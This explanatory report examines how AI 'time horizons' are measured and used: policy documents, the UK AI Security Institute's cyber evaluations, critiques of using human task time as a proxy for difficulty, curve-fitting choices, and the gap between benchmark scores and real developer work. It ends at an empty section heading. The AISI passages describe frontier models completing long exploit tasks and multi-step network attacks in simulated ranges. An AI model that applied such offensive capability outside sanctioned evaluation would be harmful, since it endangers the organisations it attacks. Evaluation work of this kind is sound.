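The passage reappeared almost word for word in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President. The title of the chapter's chart supplies the 50% success rate and the restriction to software engineering. The chart has no confidence intervals, and the text leaves out the faster growth since 2024.

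Both documents use the trend to argue for building AI faster. They call for the United States to dominate AI through deregulation and quicker permits for data centers. A steep trend makes action look urgent, but it doesn't show whether a government should speed AI up or restrain it.

The council also expects new technology to create jobs in the long run, as it has before, but it allows for an exception if AI learns to work as independently as people do. Task length is the closest thing on its list to a measure of that independence, but the council discusses the two separately.

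In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) argues for early preparation without relying on METR's chart. He draws on academic benchmarks, business surveys and employment studies. Barr sets out three scenarios, from stalled progress to a "jobless boom", and thinks the evidence so far fits gradual adoption best. He still wants society to start considering how to handle disruption while adoption is at an early stage.

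### The UK's cyber horizons

The British government measures time horizons itself, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. AISI had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by the time it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the aim as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

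AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies METR's method to hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, such as a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) per task. It reports 80% horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

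In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, so the estimate doesn't depend on any one model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% time horizons on software tasks.

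Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded both of AISI's trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take people eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. As with METR's suite, the models failed too rarely for AISI to determine their time horizons. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

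For a planner, these revisions are large. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes 4.9 doublings. Counting from that model's release in September 2025, the November estimate puts the eight-hour mark at about the end of 2028, and the February estimate in late summer 2027. Mythos Preview seems to have passed it by spring 2026. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. Still, an official who had trusted the November estimate would have expected more than two more years to prepare at that point.

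The token limit makes the results comparable over time. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But attackers don't have to keep to the limit, and AISI finds that the newest models gain the most from larger token budgets. The measured horizons therefore probably understate both how long a task the models can complete and how fast that length is growing.

An 80% success rate can be too low a standard for professional work, where companies need dependable results, and too high for judging a threat, because an attacker can often just try again. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. With a steepness of 0.6, close to METR's results for software, the tasks that an agent completes 10% of the time are about 60 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time.

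AISI also tests models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also solved the other range, which no model had done before, in three of ten. Both networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to them. AISI cautions that it can't tell from its evidence how well such models would do against defended systems, but it tells organizations to invest in basic security now.

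### Why officials would watch the trend

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, Fox writes that an overworked official with time for only one indicator should arguably follow METR's chart, and should pay more attention to its slope than to the latest point. Fox says it doesn't matter whether the best model's horizon is 12 hours or 16. At seven months per doubling, that difference is less than three months of progress. The doubling time matters far more, because if a law takes two years to pass and enforce, horizons by then would be about six times as long with four-month doublings as with seven-month ones.

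Fox also answers the complaint that METR mostly tests software work. He argues that much of AI research is software engineering, so better coding agents could help build better AI. On this view, the chart gives early warning of faster AI progress, even if it reveals little about most jobs. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much of AI research is coding.

Hours are also easier to explain than a benchmark score, because people can picture a task that takes a day. But the unit is easy to get wrong. Fox's own projections put the horizon at a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates match a trend that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, if nights and weekends are counted, so that a week is 168 hours. METR counts working time, so on the same trend a 40-hour week arrives in early 2027, a work-month in spring 2028 and a work-year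 in mid-2030. An official who relied on the explainer would think there was over a year longer to act than the trend implies.

### No harm and no threshold

Officials can't tell from a horizon what to prepare for. A 12-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody has established a horizon length at which agents become dangerous. AISI does name a kind of harm in its version, but says it can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

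A government could require safeguards for models with a 50% horizon above, say, 40 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about five to 66 hours, so a regulator couldn't have told whether that model was above the threshold. Its developer could also have disputed the success rate, the choice of tasks and the estimated human times.

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds by describing dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model has them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these practices are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law.

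In August 2026, such a trigger prompted OpenAI to restrict its Astra model to more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, as OpenAI's framework defines them. In the training work that OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, and the total hardly changed. The threshold led to a definite action within days, which no time horizon has done, but it didn't slow this training overall.

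Some triggers concern the speed of research, such as a doubled pace of AI progress. If that trigger were tied to METR's chart, it would go off when the doubling time halved, since horizons would then be growing twice as fast. On Fox's reading, this had already happened during 2024, when the doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.5. But Cunningham and colleagues found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, so the trigger would have gone off before AI was doing much to speed up research.

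Measuring the pace directly is harder. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR would not have been surprised if the factor were well below or well above two. A threshold based on pace is closer to what governments worry about than one based on time horizons, but outsiders can't check it without the company's help.

A very long horizon would not guarantee faster AI progress either. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave it 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They evidently treated success on long tasks as evidence, but still thought a tripled pace unlikely.

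### Requiring companies to report

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to track or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all other evidence comes from what companies choose to release, and the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on this subject.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for a rule requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It published its own indicators as an example. By mid-August, its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent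 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Such reports would cover real research inside the companies, which METR's public chart can't. But OpenAI admits that some easily collected indicators are hard to interpret. Its agent-days, for instance, count how long agents run, which a time horizon does not measure. Because both are given in hours or days, an official could easily confuse them.

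A reporting rule would also rely on companies to describe themselves, so someone would need to check the reports. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a review of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research. METR has also released its software for running large evaluations so that others, including at least one government unit, can use it. Neither the review nor the software is a substitute for a legal right to see a company's evidence.

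### Prepare now, or several years of warning

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a policy report that examines their argument, finds that rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that the size of the resulting acceleration and the risks are less well understood. That uncertainty isn't a strong objection to the request, because the employees wanted the government to have an option ready, and international coordination would take a long time to arrange after the need became obvious.

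Mertens and colleagues reach a calmer conclusion, even though their doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's or AISI's. They argue that governments still have time to build institutions for workers who lose their jobs, because the rising tide they found in their worker ratings suggests that change should be predictable and take several years. An official who ranked the three studies by doubling time alone would consider theirs the most alarming.

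However, they project that if the trend continued to 2030, AI would do 78% to 91% of the text-based tasks they studied better than an average worker. They treat this as an upper bound. They also point out that broad progress leaves fewer kinds of work protected, so displaced workers would have a harder time finding a safe occupation.

Much of the disagreement arises because each group has a different problem in mind. A government can extend retraining or unemployment support as AI gets steadily better at office work, and annual measurements would give it reasonable warning. Computer security leaves less time to respond, because a single model that can carry out a complete attack is a threat as soon as attackers have access to it. A policymaker could therefore accept both Mertens and colleagues' timetable for jobs and AISI's advice to strengthen defenses immediately. The timetable for jobs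 still needs another test, because the newest models in the worker ratings came out in August 2025, months before the two models that broke AISI's trends.

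## Whether human working time measures difficulty for AI

Evaluators, forecasters, economists and policymakers who use time horizons all assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time it takes people. An agent's success rate has to fall as human time rises, or there is no task length at which it passes through 50%. Each doubling of human time also has to add about the same difficulty. Otherwise, a rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 isn't the same amount of progress as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. On METR's tasks, there is good evidence that longer tasks are harder for AI, but weaker evidence that every doubling adds the same difficulty.

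### What the critics object to

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think the chart's vertical axis makes little sense. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved, their knowledge of the subject and the tools they have. Marcus and Davis ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. They call GPT-4's four-minute horizon "completely arbitrary". Someone could probably build one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would pass half of each.

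Two such sets may well exist, but METR only needs human time to separate easier tasks from harder ones across a large and varied collection. The examples show that a horizon depends on the choice of tasks, which METR accepts, but not that human time and difficulty are unrelated in METR's suite.

In some collections of tasks, human working time and difficulty for AI seem nearly unrelated. The price of a freelance job in SWE-Lancer did not predict whether a model could do it, although price also reflects how badly the client needs the work, so measured times would have been a better test. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship when it tried its method on questions about videos. In the worker ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, success barely fell as tasks got longer.

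Human working time can also overstate how hard a task is for an agent, because the agent may have memorized the solution from its training data. Witkin calculates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite carried some risk of this, and that solutions to about a third were public. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested for a similar effect by leaving out the 15% of TH1.1 tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes.

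Almost all of that drop came from the research problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR counts fewer tasks as public than Witkin does, so the check doesn't fully address his objection.

### How far off the human times could be

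Witkin's main complaint is that METR generalizes from timing a few people with similar backgrounds, which he calls unscientific. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that the original suite had only about three successful attempts per task.

He also objects that METR paid its contractors by the hour, which rewards slow work. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses that he describes. A contractor who finished a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time on it, and the fastest got a further bonus at the full rate. For someone on $80 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, finishing is worth an extra $160 and finishing first another $320, while each extra hour of work brings in $80. People with a good chance of being fastest should hurry, but those who don't expect to be earn more by taking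 their time. Some contractors probably padded their time, which would make horizons look longer than they are. This would change the trend only if they padded long tasks by a different proportion from short ones.

The small number of attempts per task is a smaller problem than an unrepresentative pool of people. Barry used tasks that several people had completed to measure how much their times vary, and found that 80% of single attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true time. If a task has four successful attempts with independent errors, their geometric mean has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the true time. These errors also partly cancel out over many tasks. Timing more people from the same pool, however, wouldn't correct for the pool being unrepresentative.

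According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Barry compared such estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A task that METR estimates at 16 hours could easily be a four-hour task.

The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR estimates. If many tasks take about four hours and the estimates vary widely, the tasks estimated at 16 hours will include many four-hour tasks. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

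Barry also tried to remove the noise from all the human times. Nobody knows the true times, so he added extra random noise, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate what they would be with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes. The method is rough, and he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR's exclusion of failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and two give up after six. METR would record a human time of about two and a half hours. If the other two would have needed at least six hours each, the geometric mean for all four is at least 3.8 hours. Kwa explained in his January note that METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That is a fair reason to exclude some failures,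 but when people run out of time or patience, that is evidence that the task is long.

In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated this effect as an increase of 28% to 47%. If that increase and Barry's noise correction both applied in full to Opus 4.6, they would nearly cancel out and leave a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours. This is only an illustration, since the two corrections may overlap, but it shows that METR's errors do not necessarily all exaggerate what AI can do.

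The 2.3-fold shift in horizons from the same reanalysis assumes an error as large as the typical spread between people, but ErnestScribbler did not find such an error. Barry's figures imply a similar spread, about 2.2-fold. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error equals less than five months of progress.

In a forum post, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14% and barely changed the doubling time. The post deserves less weight than a reviewed paper, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but ErnestScribbler published that code. The result is also unsurprising, because METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, as Kwa points out, which is more than 13 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, that range would shrink by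 1.6 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would become about eight months.

### Where longer tasks are hardly any harder

Noise in the human times is a separate problem from whether human time is the right scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI systems.

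Nguyen and Fithian inferred how hard each task is for AI from which systems solved it, rating a task as harder if only the most capable systems succeeded. They then compared this difficulty with the time the task takes humans. METR's method fits a straight line, in which difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve that in their version could flatten or steepen but never turn downwards.

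Overall, human working time predicted difficulty for AI well, which is the best evidence against Marcus and Davis's claim that the axis is arbitrary. Difficulty rose almost linearly with human time over most of the range, but it barely rose between two and 30 minutes.

A flexible curve can always fit the data more closely than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested their models on tasks left out of the fitting. They split METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Their models beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy, but for most individual AI systems the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the advantage came from systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside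 METR's 95% confidence intervals.

If the scale has a flat stretch, where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI, a tenfold rise in the horizon can represent very different amounts of progress depending on where it occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch but only 0.2 units within it.

| Rise in horizon | Doublings | Added difficulty | Time needed at one unit per four months |
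|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 units | under 3 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 units | 13 months |

The two rises are the same height on METR's chart. An AI developer that improved its models at a constant pace would seem to progress very quickly for three months and then much more slowly.

A user might also barely notice the difference between two agents at opposite ends of the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more successful than one with a four-minute horizon on tasks of every length, even though its horizon is almost four times as long.

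Marcus and Davis were partly right about GPT-4, their example, because its horizon of about four minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely depends on human time. In that range, small changes in the tasks or the results can move a horizon a long way, which may help explain why the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell so far when METR enlarged its suite.

Today's best models are far above the flat stretch, so it has little effect on their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. They calculated an ability score for each AI system that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI ability has grown, even where its minutes are wrong. This helps evaluators, who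 mainly want the trend, more than it helps an economist who needs to know which tasks an agent can do, because that calculation uses the minutes.

Nobody knows how human working time relates to difficulty for AI on tasks longer than those in TH1.1, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship has to stay a straight line. If month-long tasks are hardly any harder for AI than week-long ones, a modest improvement could make horizons rise from a week to a month. If month-long tasks are unusually hard, progress could seem to stall while models keep improving. A forecaster who extrapolates to a work-month or a work-year assumes that neither happens.

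The flat stretch could partly result from errors in METR's human times, which Nguyen and Fithian take as correct. Such errors would make the relationship look flatter than it is. Newsroom America reported that METR's new suite, TH2, relies on estimates for its much longer tasks, so the same doubt will apply to any flat stretch that appears there.

### What METR corrected in March 2026

A horizon also depends on the shape of the success curve, even if every human time is exactly right. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry explained it in his note later that month.

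METR's procedure is supposed to find the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. Until March, it subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's steepness:

fit to the data − penalty · b²

Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it made every curve a little too shallow. Most of a strong model's results are on tasks it handles well, so a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. Most of a weak model's results are on tasks it fails, so a shallower curve understates its horizon. The mistake therefore made growth look slightly faster than it was. At four months per doubling, a 20% error in the newest models' horizons equals a little over a month of growth.

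METR fixed the mistake, but the curve is still sensitive to a few surprising results. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record, yet the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's curve, a strong agent is almost certain to succeed on very short tasks, so the curve can fit a few failures there only by flattening overall, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

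Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the success curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The table shows several of his results for Opus 4.6, which was affected most because it was closest to the end of the suite.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 hours |
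| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Noise in human times removed | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and noise removed | 5 h 20 min |

Even the last value is just inside METR's confidence interval of five to 66 hours. The drop from 12 hours to five hours and 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth at the recent pace. That's a minor change for a forecast of when AI reaches month-long tasks, but the top and bottom rows lead to different answers about whether Opus 4.6 can do a full day's work.

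When Barry tested the curves on tasks they had not been fitted to, the one that predicted best gave every model the same steepness. Letting steepness vary by model, as METR does, made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise. Nguyen and Fithian found the same and used a common steepness in their own statistical models.

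Barry still thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these decisions. He also calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. METR therefore claims less for the measure than many uses of the chart require. Kwa describes a horizon as a way to convert benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people.

### Which success rate to ask for

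In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview. The model had nearly exhausted METR's suite, but only at 50% success. He argued that METR's existing tasks would still be hard enough if it asked for 80% success, and even more so at 95%. He thinks unreliability is generative AI's main weakness, and that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it.

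METR answers that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. Barry's result gives this some support. If all models have the same steepness, a model's 80% or 99% horizon is always the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so all three grow at the same rate. But a company can't use this growth rate alone to work out how long a task it can hand over when it needs 99% success.

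The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint. It compares agents' success rates with those of the people METR timed instead of with a fixed rate. If people succeed on only 40% of their attempts at very long tasks, an agent that also succeeds 40% of the time has matched them, even though such tasks are beyond its 50% horizon. This comparison is sensible for someone deciding between an agent and a contractor. But it would probably make agents look more capable than they are, because METR's contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with ability.

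"80% success" also has two reasonable definitions, as Jonas Moss points out in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An agent could succeed 80% of the time on a two-hour task of typical difficulty but only 65% of the time on average over all two-hour tasks, because some are much harder than others. METR's curve describes the average, but a manager with one ordinary task in mind may care more about the typical case.

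### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord proposed a simpler success curve in his 2025 essay on whether AI agents have a half-life. Suppose that every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. The agent's chance of getting through the whole task then shrinks like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

Under the formula, an agent that succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of 16-hour tasks, since it would have to get through eight hours of work twice. The formula has no separate parameter for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long.

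METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to test Ord's formula, because The Decoder reported both a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. From the 50% horizon alone, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's value. The next table compares Ord's curve with a logistic curve, the type METR uses, drawn through both of METR's points. The logistic curve's steepness is about 0.41. The percentages in the table are illustrative calculations from these two horizons and don't come from runs on tasks of each length.

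| Human time of task | Constant risk of failure | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99.97% | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 99% | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

The test isn't entirely fair to Ord, because METR estimated the 27 minutes from a fitted curve, and at the time the penalty on steepness was making 80% horizons too short. Barry's alternative curves raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, but doubling 27 minutes still gives only 54 minutes.

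Other models also have a wider gap than a constant risk would produce. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's formula always makes them 3.1 times shorter. This could be because tasks of the same length differ in risk. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, which is 4.7 times shorter. The risk could therefore be constant within each task, as Ord proposes, even if his formula gives the wrong curve for the whole suite.

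METR's data show large differences between tasks that human time doesn't explain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, if runs were independent and success depended only on human time, an agent should get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. They found that the actual figure was 83%, so for most tasks, an agent either can do the task or can't.

The choice between these curves matters much less for the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to AI results on mathematical programming puzzles. Both ranked the models similarly and gave 50% horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study cautions that a fitted horizon summarizes results on one benchmark and doesn't show how a model's reasoning breaks down.

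### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

At 99% success, the horizon for Opus 4.5 is about four minutes on the curve with a constant risk of failure and seven seconds on the logistic curve, a factor of almost 40. Even curves that agree at 50% and 80% can disagree at 99%. A Weibull curve, one of the alternatives Barry tried, lets the risk of failure fall as a task goes on. Drawn through the same 50% and 80% points, it gives a horizon of two and a half seconds.

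For some uses, this difference changes the forecast by almost two years. Suppose a company wants an agent that succeeds on 99% of one-hour tasks. If the risk of failure is constant, the agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours. Under the logistic curve, it needs about 2,600 hours, well over a work-year. If the horizon doubles every four months from Opus 4.5's level, agents would reach 69 hours in about 15 months and 2,600 hours in about three years.

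METR can't settle the matter with its existing tasks. With 20 different tasks of about the same length, an agent whose true success rate is 99% has an 82% chance of completing all of them. An agent at 97% has a 54% chance, although it fails three times as often. With 300 tasks, the better agent would be expected to fail three and the worse one nine, which makes them much easier to tell apart. Kwa thinks METR would need 300 tasks in every band of task length, but TH1.1 has only 228 in total. Running the same 20 tasks more often wouldn't help much, because agents usually get the same result each time.

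The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR finds it hard to design such tasks and to time people on them reliably. If the logistic curve is accurate for Opus 4.5, METR would need hundreds of different tasks that each take a person a few seconds, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults.

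## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, but most paid work has neither. Forecasters who use test horizons to predict when research will be automated assume that agents do about as well inside an AI company as on the tests, or worse by a factor that can be estimated. Critics and many economists expect a large, lasting gap between test results and real work. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says the two camps trust different evidence. People who see AI as a normal technology look at markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry.

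Whether the gap between test and real-work horizons is growing matters more than its size. Suppose horizons on real work are ten times shorter than on tests. If both double every four months, real work trails the tests by about 13 months, and forecasters can correct for that lag. If the real-work horizon doubles every eight months while the test horizon still doubles every four, the gap grows from tenfold to 28-fold in a year and 80-fold in two, so forecasters can't use a fixed correction.

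### Messy tasks

METR first looked for a gap between test tasks and real work within its own suite. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that tend to make real work harder than a test, such as a limited resource, a novel problem or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of leveling off.

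No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, counting only those of a minute or longer. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this METR's headline result. It is out of date as a description of what agents can do, since the best model in that analysis had a time horizon of about an hour. His complaint about realism holds up better, because a program had to be able to score every task, so even the messiest were only mildly messy. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

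METR also gave agents a few real issues from its own code, and had both outside contractors and the code's maintainers fix them. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' results agreed with their test horizons only when METR measured the issues in contractor time. Measured in maintainer time, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a horizon of seven to 24 minutes. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but a company deciding whether to use an agent will compare it with its own staff.

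### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring may overstate agents' abilities even when the tasks are real. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time.

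The researchers then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke formatting rules. One of the four also had a fault in its main function that the tests it passed had missed.

Submissions that aren't usable as they stand can still be useful. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing submissions and 42 minutes for each of the full 15, still well under 1.3 hours. These are rough guesses, made by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, and they leave out the time spent instructing the agent and finding its mistakes. The two projects also have stricter standards than much commercial software.

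In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that scores solutions with tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of those, and METR divided every model's acceptance rate by that figure.

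Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from untidy code to not solving the problem at all. The acceptance rate did not reflect some of the progress between models. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality.

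METR also turned both kinds of score into horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon, scored by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Sonnet 4.5, the gap of six to seven times equals 10 or 11 months of growth at four months per doubling. METR advises against also reading a slower trend from the table, even though the first column doubles 3.6 times from top to bottom and the last only twice. The benchmark's task lengths cover a narrow range, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two doubling times is 160 months wide. Success rates gave a slightly stronger hint of slower progress under maintainer review, but it disappeared when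 METR kept only models that were the best available at the time.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. This makes the study better evidence about agents working alone than about agents whose work is reviewed by a colleague.

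### Trials with working developers

A productivity trial avoids the problem of scoring because it measures how long people take to finish work to their own standard. In early 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

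Many of the tasks took people about an hour, the length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on METR's tests. METR suggested that the scoring gap explains part of the contradiction. A developer who receives code that works but breaks the project's rules has to read it, fix it and sometimes throw it away. The choice of developers probably mattered too, since they knew their projects very well and would have been fast on their own.

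METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

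Others took part but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time for three of them by 60% and make no difference to the rest. AI would save this developer 18% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out, the trial shows no effect.

Another problem, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter, is that many developers now run several agents at once. Someone might finish three one-hour tasks side by side in 90 minutes. Timed separately, each task took 50% longer, even though the developer's output per hour doubled. METR believes that the newer tools speed developers up by more than its raw data show, but it can no longer say by how much.

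Company records avoid these difficulties but have others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which the maintainer reviews give good reason to doubt.

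### OpenAI's records of its own research

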